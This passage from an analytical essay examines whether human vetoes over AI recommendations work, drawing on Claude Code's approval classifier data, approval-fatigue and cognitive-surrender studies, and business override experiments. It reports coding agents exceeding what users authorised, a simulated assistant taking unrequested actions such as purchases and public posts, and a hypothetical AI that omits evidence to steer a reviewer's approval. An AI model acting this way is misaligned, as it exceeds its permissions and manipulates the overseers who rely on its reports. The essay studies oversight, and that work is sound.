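A catch rate is also incomplete without a false-alarm rate, since a gate that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its own staff. The classifier also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Those 52 cases were probably harder to judge than the planted commands, because the agent was trying to help and the question was what the user had agreed to.

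More careful testers would probably have narrowed the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but only a very large improvement would have closed it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop paying close attention to them, which researchers call approval fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's block rate did not change.

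Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue is still the most natural explanation, but the experiment did not track individual testers as they tired.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to run a single command or take a similar step, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting a task. A command is one technical step among dozens or hundreds, whereas a plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, and users have a reason to read it because it determines what they will get.

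The 39% does not measure how often users catch bad plans either, because a user may reject a safe plan when she wants a different design. It does suggest that the same people who approve small requests with little scrutiny will read and dispute a larger proposal.

Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful action if the request doesn't show the danger. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files. They describe a request to run an ordinary build command, which assembles a program from its parts. If one of those parts is malicious, the command can also read the user's private login key, and a reviewer could not tell this from the request.

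Many users who can veto an AI's actions give up that power because the approval requests keep interrupting them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

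### A simulated day with an assistant

Fatigue can't explain every failure, because people also approve bad requests in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 American adults who did not work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The whole study took about 11 minutes.

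The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went further than the user had asked, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of participants decided whether to allow each action. For another group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Members of the last group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

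| Who decided | Participants | Requests for overreaching actions | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 238 | 96 (40%) |
| An AI model, with referrals to the participant | 44 | 308 | 142 (46%) |
| The participant's own rules, with referrals under "ask" | 35 | 199 | 133 (67%) |

The people who decided on every action approved about 94% of the actions that the tasks required and 40% of the overreaching ones, so they were not clicking at random. Their approval of overreaching actions also varied widely by request. Thirty of the 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, they approved about 32% of the overreaching actions.

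The AI model in the study referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants and only three of the others, so most of the requests they saw were ones they should have refused. They still approved nearly half. A company that uses software to pick out doubtful recommendations for human review could have the same problem, even if the software filters accurately.

The participants who wrote rules mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests, and Yan could not establish why they approved so many. These participants saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, so their requests are not strictly comparable with those of the other groups. Yan also assigned 19 of the group's 35 participants without randomisation, to make up its numbers. But the group still blocked less overreach than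 the others when Yan left out the later recruits.

People sometimes welcome an overreaching action, as a traveller may be glad of $12 insurance that she forgot to request, but preference does not explain all the approvals. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants what the assistant should be allowed to do. The participants with rules later received 56 requests for actions that they themselves had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

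Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, so a company learns little by asking its reviewers whether they feel in control.

People may have been more relaxed because no real money or private data was at risk. But they had only 18 actions to review, described in plain language, and nothing else to do.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answer

A reviewer who reads carefully may still adopt the AI's reasoning as her own. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender" and test it in three experiments. Participants answered seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

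Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and were free to ignore it. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. The table shows how often they then followed a wrong answer.

| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Wrong answers followed |
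|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 359, of whom 238 had the chatbot | No time limit | 79.8% |
| 2 | 485 | No time limit | 74.6% |
| 2 | | 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% |
| 3 | 450 | No bonus or feedback | 80.0% |
| 3 | | Bonus and immediate feedback | 57.7% |

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Chatbot users' average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were false.

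The time limit in the second experiment made people less accurate overall but hardly changed how often they followed wrong answers. This is a little surprising, since one would expect hurried reviewers to rely on the machine more. It suggests that giving reviewers more time may not be enough if they don't use it to check the machine's answers.

The third experiment had the most encouraging result. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received from the AI, compared with 20.0% among people without the bonus or feedback. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so this experiment can't separate their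 effects.

The figure of about 80% overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give unaided, and people without the chatbot also got more than half of their answers wrong. Someone who "followed" it might have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because it compares randomly assigned groups.

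A veto is also easier than the task Shaw and Nave set, because a reviewer can reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. Across the three experiments, people who had received a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one 19.7% of the time. In another 7.1% of cases, they rejected it but gave a different wrong answer. Those cases were failures on the quiz, but a reviewer who did the same would have stopped a bad recommendation.

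### When reviewers disagree and are right

The best evidence for human reviewers comes from people who could examine the case themselves. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes 32,501 chest scans that radiologists at the American hospital group Northwell Health examined over 18 months with the help of Aidoc software, which looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists and the software agreed on 97.8% of the scans. Chest specialists reviewed the roughly 700 disagreements and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them.

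A radiologist who rejects a clot flagged by the software is doing something close to a veto, and the specialists found these rejections correct 85.6% of the time. When radiologists reported a clot the software had missed, they were right in 89.8% of cases. Reviewers can therefore approve about 98% of recommendations and still show good judgement when they disagree with the software.

But these figures describe the quality of the vetoes, not the catch rate. The specialists reviewed only scans on which human and software disagreed, so mistakes made by both would not show up. Those mistakes are the costly ones for a company, because the reviewer has approved a bad recommendation and nobody knows. Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, the study's lead author, has also stressed that it looked back at past cases and was not a study of diagnostic accuracy, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms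 need for strong AI oversight*.

Research on broken bones has a similar limitation. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists who could overrule an AI system judged 1,067 of 1,143 cases correctly, while the system alone got 1,075 right. The radiologists' 76 errors and the system's 68 add up to the 144 cases on which they disagreed, so either they never made the same mistake or the study could not detect shared mistakes.

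Those numbers also mean the radiologists were right in slightly less than half of the disagreements. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors did worse, reaching the correct diagnosis in only 33 of the 104 cases where they rejected the AI's. The Northwell result therefore does not show that expert vetoes are generally sound, and a wrong veto also does harm.

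Expert reviewers can also miss errors that they would have caught without the AI. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had failed to mark an abnormality. Radiologists working without the AI detected 71% of those abnormalities, and radiologists using it detected 39%. Eye tracking suggested that those using the AI searched less thoroughly when it had not marked the abnormality. The set of images was small, but the radiologists using the AI missed these abnormalities even though they had the full image in front of them.

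An older example from outside medicine is more favourable. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. A technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's permission. The workers did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could notice when a score did not fit it.

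### Why a high approval rate proves little

Approval rates often rise after a company introduces an AI system, which can be good or bad. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at another American hospital system through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in their first year with it and 12% by the second. They may have learned which flags to trust, or they may have begun to defer to the software. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the data fit either explanation.

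Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them. The hospital could not tell from these rates alone which radiologists were careful.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly vetoes 1% of the 970 good ones. She blocks 24 bad recommendations and about 10 good ones, so she approves 96.6% of the total. An inattentive reviewer also vetoes 1% of the good ones but catches only 13.6% of the bad ones, the rate among Anthropic's testers. He blocks about four bad recommendations and about 10 good ones, so he approves 98.6%.

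| Reviewer | Bad recommendations blocked | Good recommendations blocked | Approval rate | Bad recommendations that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 24 | 10 | 96.6% | 6 |
| Inattentive | 4 | 10 | 98.6% | 26 |
| Vetoes 34 at random, unread | 1 | 33 | 96.6% | 29 |

The inattentive reviewer lets through more than four times as many bad recommendations as the careful one, but their approval rates differ by only two percentage points. A reviewer who opens no files and vetoes 34 recommendations at random has the same approval rate as the careful reviewer but stops one bad recommendation out of 30.

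In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of good recommendations that the reviewer vetoes, then

approval rate = 1 − [*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*].

When *e* is small, the catch rate has little effect on the approval rate. A company usually doesn't know *e* either, and it changes whenever the supplier updates the system. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, the careful reviewer would approve 98.9%, more than the inattentive reviewer did in the first example. A manager who compared the two rates would mistake the careful reviewer for the rubber stamp.

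The same applies to Claude Code's 97% approval rate. Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users click without reading, but careful users would also approve about 97% of requests if nearly all were safe. The planted commands are much better evidence, because Anthropic knew in advance that each one was dangerous.

The rejection rates that IMDA suggests tracking are still useful at the extremes, since a rate of zero over thousands of cases would be worth investigating. But to estimate a catch rate, a company needs cases whose faults it already knows. If it slipped 20 flawed test recommendations into each reviewer's files over a year, making sure none could take effect, it could expect the careful reviewer to catch 16 and the inattentive one about three.

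### From code and quizzes to business decisions

None of these experiments tested managers with a veto over business recommendations, so their percentages may not hold for companies. But some of the same conditions occur in business, most clearly where one person approves many small, similar items. A clerk who checks hundreds of price changes or refunds a day is in much the same position as a programmer approving commands, and probably tires in the same way.

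For an operations director who reviews 20 shop closures a year, each proposed closure resembles the plans that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the time, because it is a full proposal with visible consequences and she will have to live with the result. She is also accountable for the decision, unlike a paid tester or someone solving puzzles for 20 cents. But accountability can make her less likely to use her veto if she expects more blame for rejecting the system's advice than for following it.

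In other respects her task is harder. Anyone who read Anthropic's planted commands with the necessary knowledge could see that they were dangerous, and participants could check the puzzle answers with simple arithmetic. But a forecast that leaves out a new housing estate looks like any other, so she can read the whole file and still have no reason to object.

The director will also get little of the feedback that, together with pay, doubled the rejection of wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Their participants learned within seconds whether they had answered correctly. She will never see what a shop she agreed to close would have earned, but if she vetoes a closure and the shop loses money, the loss will appear in the accounts under her name. Over several years she would learn more about her mistaken vetoes than about her mistaken approvals, which could teach her to approve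 more.

The radiologists at Northwell and the hotline workers in Allegheny County had the scan or the caller's story as well as the machine's output. The mammogram experiment shows that such evidence doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors, but without it they can find only the errors visible in the recommendation itself. The model clause requires the shop manager's comments, which give the director a similar chance of noticing the housing estate. With only the system's summary, she would be closer to someone approving a build command whose text doesn't show what it will do.

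## When does a human veto cost more than it saves?

A human veto costs more than it saves when the AI is seldom wrong, when its mistakes do little damage, or when the reviewer misses most of them. Every review takes time, and reviewers block some good recommendations along with the bad ones. A company that requires human review of everything its AI recommends incurs these losses thousands of times, often where there are almost no mistakes to catch.

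### What one review is worth

Suppose the shop chain's system recommends bulk orders of seasonal stock, such as garden furniture, and a manager can veto each order. The value of her review depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the share of recommendations that are wrong;
- *d*, the share of wrong recommendations that she catches;
- *L*, the loss the company avoids when she blocks a wrong one;
- *f*, the share of good recommendations that she vetoes by mistake;
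- *G*, the gain the company forgoes when she does so;
- *c*, the cost of the review, mainly her time.

On average, reviewing one recommendation is worth

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G* − *c*.

Suppose 3% of the orders are wrong, and each wrong order would lose the chain £50,000 on unsold goods. A good order earns £20,000, the manager vetoes 1% of the good ones, and a review costs £150. If she catches 80% of the wrong orders, the average review prevents £1,200 in losses, forgoes £194 from vetoed good orders and costs £150, for a net gain of £856. If she catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, the average review prevents only £204 in losses, for a net loss of £140, and the chain would do better to skip the reviews. She has to catch about 23% to break even.

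A manager who catches so little may be spending less than £150 worth of time on the review. If she clicks through each order in a minute, the review costs almost nothing and is worth about £10. Such a veto offers little protection, but a company could keep it for years without noticing any loss.

The next table shows how the result changes as the AI makes fewer mistakes and as each mistake costs more.

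| Share of orders that are wrong | Loss from a wrong order | Manager catches 80% | Manager catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | £50,000 | £856 | −£140 |
| 1% | £50,000 | £52 | −£280 |
| 0.1% | £50,000 | −£310 | −£343 |
| 0.1% | £500,000 | £50 | −£282 |
| 0.1% | £5 million | £3,650 | £330 |

At the original stakes, even the careful manager costs more than she saves when fewer than about 0.9% of orders are wrong. If a mistake costs £5 million, a careless review covers its cost at an error rate of 0.1%.

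The table keeps the gain from a good order at £20,000 throughout, so it overstates the veto's value when the stakes are high. A larger order usually has more to gain as well as more to lose. If both figures in the first row were ten times larger, the careful manager's review would be worth £9,910, but the careless manager's would still lose £50. The size of a decision alone therefore doesn't justify a veto. A veto is most valuable where a mistake costs far more than a good recommendation earns, as with an irreversible step.

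The table also assumes that the manager stays equally alert as the system improves, which is doubtful. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that a more reliable AI can make it harder to motivate people to stay vigilant. If the error rate fell from 3% to 1% and the manager's catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, each review would lose £98 instead of earning £52.

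In Qi and Wang's mathematical model, workers divide limited effort among projects, and those who overrate the AI withdraw too much effort from each one. Over some range, a better AI then leads to worse joint results. This doesn't happen when workers judge the AI accurately. The result is theoretical, but it gives a company a reason to measure the catch rate again after each upgrade.

### What happened when managers overruled the software

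A US car parts retailer ran the closest thing to a direct test of a business veto. Its software flagged slow-selling products for removal from the shelves, and its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested whether the buyers were right by having some stores follow the buyers' decisions while a random selection of other stores ignored them.

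In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, stores that honoured buyers' vetoes made 5.77% less profit, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For products new to the market, however, the buyers' decisions raised profit by more than 23%. New parts have no sales history for software to analyse, but buyers hear from suppliers which parts car dealers are ordering for warranty repairs. The software did better on older products, which made up most of the range, so the vetoes reduced profit overall.

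Hiring managers who often overruled a test also did badly. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that filled simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. A computerised test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still choose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Managers who made such exceptions at a rate one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6–7% less time.

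These managers might have met weak green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at people whom a manager had first passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for red ones stayed about 14% longer than those reds. The gap between passed-over greens and yellows was only 4%, which is too uncertain to mean much. The managers' exceptions also did not bring in noticeably more productive workers.

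The companies didn't assign discretion at random. The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all declined would look as if she had overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs.

A recent study of lending is more favourable to human judgement. At a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, an AI model recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the borrower online for about half an hour and decides. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined 18,490 loans from 2024. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. Yet the officers reduced the value of about 43% of the loans.

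Officers added more value when their notes recorded information the model could not easily get, such as whether the borrower's family would help out. They added less when they came from the borrower's home town, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working at the busiest hours. The estimate for the AI assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on its smaller, higher-interest loans, so the average gain is less certain than it looks.

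The officers' gain came mostly from changing the amount lent, and they rarely rejected a loan that the AI had approved. The lender therefore benefited from their power to override the AI, and would have gained little if they could only veto loans.

Zalando, an online fashion retailer, sets most of its prices by algorithm, but its category managers can discount products further. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which software blocked these managers' discounts. The first blocked only discounts that a forecast had ranked in the bottom half, and profit rose. The second, with about 650,000 products, blocked all of the managers' discounts. Revenue fell on the products concerned, and profit did not change significantly overall, but blocking the discounts that the forecast ranked in the top half reduced profit.

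Zalando's managers knew about fashion trends that the pricing algorithm had missed, but they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm priced each country separately. Zalando could predict fairly well which of the managers' decisions would pay off. A company could use a similar forecast to choose which vetoes to review again, but if the forecast cancelled vetoes automatically, the reviewer's veto would no longer be binding.

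### When two judges are worse than one

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 laboratory experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Here *g* is roughly the gap between two averages divided by how widely individual results vary.

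The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI scored 73%, and people with the AI's advice scored 69%. In another on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI scored 73%, and the combination scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This is a problem for a veto, since a company usually hands a task to an AI because the AI does it better.

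The same team's update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find and analyse new studies of generative AI. By October 2026 it included 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test the second result. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Participants in these experiments mostly had to give an answer rather than a yes or no, so the results provide little evidence of how large a veto's effect would be.

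Businesses can successfully divide work between AI and people. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, where an AI agent resolved some standard customer enquiries and people could intervene. Across 680,676 chats, service became faster without a material change in quality. The overall result doesn't show how much the interventions contributed to that quality.

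In the business studies, people improved results when they had information the software lacked, but worsened them when they weighed the same information less well or had other motives. At the fashion chain Zara, managers who departed more often from software's markdown advice earned less revenue. IESE, a Spanish business school, explains that these managers were used to weekly stock reports and wanted to clear the shelves quickly, while the software was designed to increase revenue over the whole sale.

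Reviewers also differ from one another, so an average is a poor guide to any particular reviewer. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did no better than chance when they overrode the algorithm, but the best 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness.

The human advantage may also shrink, because much of what buyers and loan officers knew came from conversations, which AI systems can now hold. A current system might be able to ring a supplier, for example, which the car-parts software could not do. Human-AI Coevolution, a website that summarises research, describes a hiring experiment in which 54% of candidates screened through AI-assisted video interviews passed the final human interview, compared with 34% of those screened by their CVs.

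Managers at Amazon's warehouses repeatedly overrode an AI system's staffing recommendations, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*. They complained that the system pulled people away from urgent work and ignored differences between employees. Amazon concluded that the system could not deliver its benefits if nobody followed it, and reportedly plans to restrict the overrides. Without a trial like the car-parts retailer's, it is hard to know whether Amazon or its managers are right.

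### Can a veto make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight can do harm even if each review costs little. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and concluded that such policies make faulty tools acceptable without fixing them. If people distrust a tool so much that they want frequent overrides, he argues, the agency should improve it or stop using it. If the tool leaves out something important, the agency should add it, because people cannot reliably balance a tool's advice against the factors it omits.

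Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias in the score, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, and allowing that brings back the court's original worries.

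A company could make the same mistake. If the shop chain's forecasts regularly leave out new housing, the directors might never pay anyone to add planning data to the system because they feel reassured that a human can veto each closure.

Green's choice between fixing a tool and dropping it is a little too simple, though. The car-parts software worked well for most products but badly for new ones, which is where the buyers' vetoes were valuable. But Green could reply that the retailer should stop using the software on new products. Kesavan and Kushwaha similarly suggested letting buyers choose which products to stock and leaving the software to distribute them among the stores.

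Green would still give people a role, and he proposes that an agency first justify its use of an algorithm in writing, including evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval. A company has no electorate, but its board could refuse to count a veto as a safeguard until someone has measured how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

### Who takes the blame

A veto also attaches a named person to every decision. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that this person may be blamed for failures they could hardly control. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and bought it.

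Elish describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble.

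The operations director could end up in a similar position if she approves a closure based on a file that leaves out the housing estate. The log, which is designed to be impossible to edit, includes her name but may omit the people who chose the forecasting software, decided what goes into the file and gave her 20 cases at once.

Fear of blame also changes how reviewers decide. A director who fears punishment for approving a bad closure will veto more good ones, which raises *f*. If she fears punishment for vetoing, she will approve more bad ones, which lowers *d*. Sharing the blame with the system, as Albright suggests Kentucky's bail judges did, gives her another reason to agree with it.

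### What the formula leaves out

An average can hide a loss that a company would not survive. The formula counts a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £50 million as £50,000, but that loss would bankrupt a chain with £20 million in reserve, leaving it no chance to recover through later gains. The formula also treats mistakes as separate events, but a faulty update can put the same mistake into every order that week, and a manager who notices it in one order can stop the rest.

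Unsupervised pricing software has made large errors. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions a textbook priced at $23 million and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A human veto would have stopped these errors, but a rule keeping every price between a set minimum and maximum would have done the same at almost no cost. The case for a human veto is stronger when nobody could have written the rule in advance.

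Amazon limits overrides in its warehouses but is adding checks to some software changes. After outages on its retail site, it told engineers in March 2026 that it would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shop (Fortune, 2026). Slowing down a few dangerous changes causes far less delay than reviewing all of them. The veto rule should state the exact thresholds for review.

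Some decisions also need a human for reasons other than accuracy. Green, despite his doubts, accepts that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics or context, and notes that people find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. An employee facing dismissal may reasonably want someone to hear her side, even if the system is right 99 times out of 100. This argument is much weaker for an order of garden furniture. It also fails if the reviewer signs without considering the employee's case, because she then gets only the appearance of a hearing.

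Another reason to keep a named reviewer is that a company can question, retrain or dismiss a manager but cannot hold software responsible. Elish warns about people who carry responsibility without control, which is at least as much a reason to give the reviewer better information and more time as it is to remove her. The company should also record who chose the system and who set her caseload, and hold those people responsible for their part.

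Finally, a company that stops reviewing its system's recommendations may lose the ability to review them. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* points out that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to keep up their skills. If the shop chain let its system choose closures for ten years, it might have nobody left who could tell a bad closure from a good one when the system failed. Clicking through approvals would not prevent this either. The director would learn more by working out a few closures herself from the raw figures each year. Comparing her choices with the system's would also help her find out whether its error rate had changed.

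## Who decides when the AI has chosen the options?

When an AI system has chosen the options and written up the evidence, it can determine most of a decision that a human formally makes. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) quotes one worker as saying, "The AI recommendation becomes the starting point." The reviewer can still veto any proposal that she recognises as worse than refusing, but otherwise the outcome depends on what the system shows her.

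Economists and political scientists worked out most of the theory decades ago. They were writing about managers who rely on subordinates and about voters who can only accept or reject a budget, but the reasoning applies to AI with a few changes.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one is so bad that the boss would never pick blindly. The boss learns everything about the projects with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing, and the subordinate does the same with probability *e*. The boss's favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the subordinate's favourite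 is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is greater than 0 and at most 1 and measures how well their interests match.

The boss can always overrule him. If she is informed, she does so whenever she prefers another project. If she is uninformed, she approves whatever he proposes, because it is probably worth something and refusing is worth nothing. Her expected payoff is

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α × *B* − the cost of investigating.

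The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

The boss also chooses how hard to investigate. The more the subordinate knows and the better their interests match, the less she gains by checking. Suppose that reaching a probability *E* of being informed costs her ½*E*²*B*. Her best choice is then *E* = 1 − α*e*. The table applies this to the shop chain, with the operations director as the boss and an AI system as the subordinate.

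| | Mediocre system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is informed (*e*) | 60% | 100% |
| Match with her interests (α) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance that she informs herself (*E*) | 70% | 10% |
| Chance that the system in effect decides | 18% | 90% |
| Her expected payoff | 0.545*B* | 0.905*B* |

With the better system, the director gives up nearly all her real authority and is much better off. Rubber-stamping can therefore be sensible, and a company should not assume that a reviewer who does it is lazy. But it is sensible only if she is right about α. If she believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.3, she still investigates only 10% of the time, and her payoff falls to 0.365*B*. She could have had 0.545*B* by investigating more often. She is also unlikely to discover her mistake because she investigates so rarely.

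Aghion and Tirole's main argument for handing over formal authority is that a subordinate works harder when nobody can overrule him. This argument hardly applies to AI, because software doesn't reduce its effort when a director rejects its plans. A company that keeps a veto over an AI system therefore gives up less than one that keeps a veto over an ambitious manager.

Even an uninformed boss can sometimes use her formal authority. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if some of the projects would lose her money, she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has shown her evidence that rules those projects out. This works only with what they call hard information, which she can easily verify. The director could refuse to consider any closure unless the file includes the council's planning register, where she can look up new housing herself. A forecast of the shop's profits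 is soft information, because she cannot quickly check it.

Real authority is hard to measure. One could count how often the boss overrules the subordinate, but Aghion and Tirole warn that a subordinate may never propose what he expects the boss to reject. Few vetoes could therefore mean that the veto is either very weak or very strong. They also suggest finding out whom people in the organisation try to win over. If suppliers start writing their bids to suit the ranking software and stop visiting the purchasing manager, the software's ranking probably decides who gets the contract.

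### The power to make the proposal

Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, examine how far a proposer can push someone who can only say yes or no. They had in mind American school districts, where officials propose a budget and residents vote on it. If the voters reject it, spending reverts to a level the law sets in advance. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposer the agenda setter.

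Suppose the chain has 100 shops and the director thinks 90 would be ideal. The AI's objective is best met by 60, perhaps because it gives too much weight to rent. The director dislikes having too many shops as much as having too few, so she judges any number by its distance from 90. If she vetoes the plan, the chain keeps all 100 shops, which is 10 too many, so she will accept anything from 80 to 100. The AI proposes 80, the acceptable number closest to 60, and she approves it.

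The director is no better off than if nobody had proposed anything, since 80 is as far from her ideal as 100. (She is indifferent between the two, so a cautious proposer would ask for 81.) Only the AI's objective has benefited from the change. But her veto has kept the chain from falling to 60, and she can't end up worse off than she started.

She loses that protection if the AI also shapes her view of what happens when she refuses. In its summary, the AI might assume that every landlord will raise the rent and leave out three who have offered to lower it. Keeping 100 shops then looks as bad to her as running 110 really would be, which is 20 more than her ideal. She will therefore accept 70, which is 20 fewer than her ideal. The AI proposes 70, she approves it, and the chain is worse off by her own standards than if she had vetoed the plan.

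In general, if her ideal is *m* shops and refusing looks as bad to her as having *s* shops, where *s* is above *m*, the lowest number she will accept is 2*m* − *s*. Exaggerating *s* by one more shop lowers that number by one.

| If she refuses, she expects the equivalent of | The AI proposes | Distance from her ideal of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 shops, because she can close the worst five herself | 85 | 5 |
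| 100 shops, the true status quo | 80 | 10 |
| 110 shops | 70 | 20 |
| 120 shops | 60 | 30 |

A veto therefore limits the harm only if the reviewer knows what happens when she refuses. She also needs an accurate description of the proposal, but she is more likely to get that because the file is about the proposal. The model clause for the shop chain entitles the director to be told the exact action and the evidence against it, but fails to entitle her to an account of what will happen to the shop if she refuses.

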